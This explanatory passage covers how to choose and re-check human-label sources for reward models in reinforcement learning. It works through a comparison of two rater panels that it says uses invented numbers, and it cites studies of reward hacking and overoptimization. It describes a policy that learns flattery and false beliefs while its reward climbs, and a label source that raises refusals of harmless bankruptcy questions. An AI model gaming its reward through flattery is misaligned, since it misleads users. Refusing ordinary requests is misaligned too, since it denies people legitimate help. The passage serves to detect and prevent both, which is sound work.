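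*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a usable definition of when exploitation begins. The researchers planted known biases in a judge and compared its rewards with those of a clean version. They date the onset of exploitation to the point where both the reward gap and the shortcut behaviour have passed set thresholds. Biases towards a certain tone or wording tended to take effect early, while the model's habit of praising its own answers emerged later. A short trial is therefore more likely to catch a judge's bias towards certain wording than its bias towards self-praise.

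Serious failures can be rare, so measuring them takes many test requests. If the model gives usable help on none of 300 dangerous requests, the true rate of such help could still be as high as 1%, by the usual 95% limit of about 3/n, where n is the number of requests. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 requests before training and another 1,140 after it.

### A worked decision with invented numbers

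Suppose a developer is using reinforcement learning to train an assistant to answer questions about household finance. Panel A is a large crowd of raters, and Panel B is a smaller trained group whose labels cost twice as much. The developer trains a reward model on each panel's labels, starting from a model in the same lineage as the policy, and runs the trial with three random seeds per panel. The numbers in this example are invented.

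| Check | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 81% (kappa 0.62) | 72% (kappa 0.44) |
| 200 ordinary known-answer questions | 84% | 89% |
| 100 known-answer questions where the wrong response flatters the user | 58% | 84% |
| Agreement with the majority of three experts | 72% | 80% |
| Reward model's score on RewardBench 2 | 68 | 66 |
| Accuracy on 500 pairs of the policy's own responses | 63% | 70% |
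| Reward variance on a common scale | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Best-of-16 win rate against the starting policy | 57% | 59% |
| Trial win rate at the second of eight checkpoints | 60% | 55% |
| Trial win rate at the last checkpoint | 54% | 60% |
| False beliefs endorsed (12% before training) | 27% | 13% |
| Dangerous requests answered (2% before) | 2% | 1% |
| Harmless requests refused (6% before) | 5% | 11% |

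Panel A's raters agree with each other more often, but they scored only 58% on the flattery questions, which suggests that they agree partly because they share a preference for responses that side with the user. The 5-point difference on ordinary known-answer questions could be chance, and the benchmark scores are too close to matter.

Panel B's reward model is 7 points more accurate than Panel A's on the policy's own responses. Panel A's model has higher reward variance, so a policy trained on it should learn faster, but part of what it learns may be flattery. The best-of-16 results don't show which source is better, because a 2-point difference is within the margin of error with 800 comparisons each.

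In the short training run, Panel A's policy improves faster at first, then gets worse while its reward keeps rising. A developer who stopped at the second checkpoint would have chosen Panel A. At the last checkpoint, Panel B's policy wins 56% of about 800 direct comparisons with Panel A's (58%, 57% and 53% for the three pairs of seeds).

Before the trial, the developer decided to reject any source that raised the model's rate of endorsing false beliefs or refusing harmless requests by more than 3 points. Panel A far exceeds the first limit. Buying more of its cheaper labels wouldn't help, because its raters tend to err in the same direction. Panel B exceeds the second limit, raising refusals by 5 points.

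The developer reads the refusals and finds that Panel B's raters had applied an instruction about illegal schemes to ordinary questions about bankruptcy. The developer rewrites the instruction, has the raters relabel the 400 affected pairs, trains a new reward model, and repeats the on-policy test and the trial. Refusals of harmless requests fall to 7% and the other results barely change, so the developer chooses Panel B.

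It would have been cheaper to use Panel A for most pairs and Panel B only for those where the user states a belief, but that mixture is a new source and would have to pass the same checks.

### Repeating the checks during training

Suppose the trial ended 12 nats from the starting policy, and the developer expects the full run to reach 30. Nobody has tested the reward model on responses the policy will write beyond 12 nats, so the developer should schedule checks of it at 12 nats and at regular intervals afterwards.

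At each check, the developer samples responses from the current policy, has trusted judges label about 200 new pairs, and repeats the alignment tests. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about 6 points, so a fall in the reward model's accuracy from 70% to 60% would stand out but a fall to 67% would not. The developer should also compare response length and the share of tied groups with earlier values. If the reward keeps rising while the independent win rate falls at two checks in a row, the developer should stop the run and return to the last good checkpoint.

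A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't replace these checks. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, increasing it had an effect similar to stopping training early. The true score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

The developer can instead collect fresh labels on the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true score roughly follows

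gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

In this formula, d is the square root of the distance in nats, and α and β again describe the reward model's initial usefulness and the effect of its flaws. If the developer divides d into k equal parts and trains a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 8, the predicted gain is 3.0 with one reward model and 6.3 with four.

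That estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the square-root distances can be added together. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the parts become very short. The estimate also assumes that the labels are correct. Fresh labels can cover responses that were missing from a reward model's earlier training data, but a panel that likes flattery will still reward flattery in those responses.

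The developer should also test the raters on new known-answer questions made from the current policy's right and wrong answers. If Panel B's raters accept more wrong answers than they did before training, the developer should get the next labels from experts or an answer checker.
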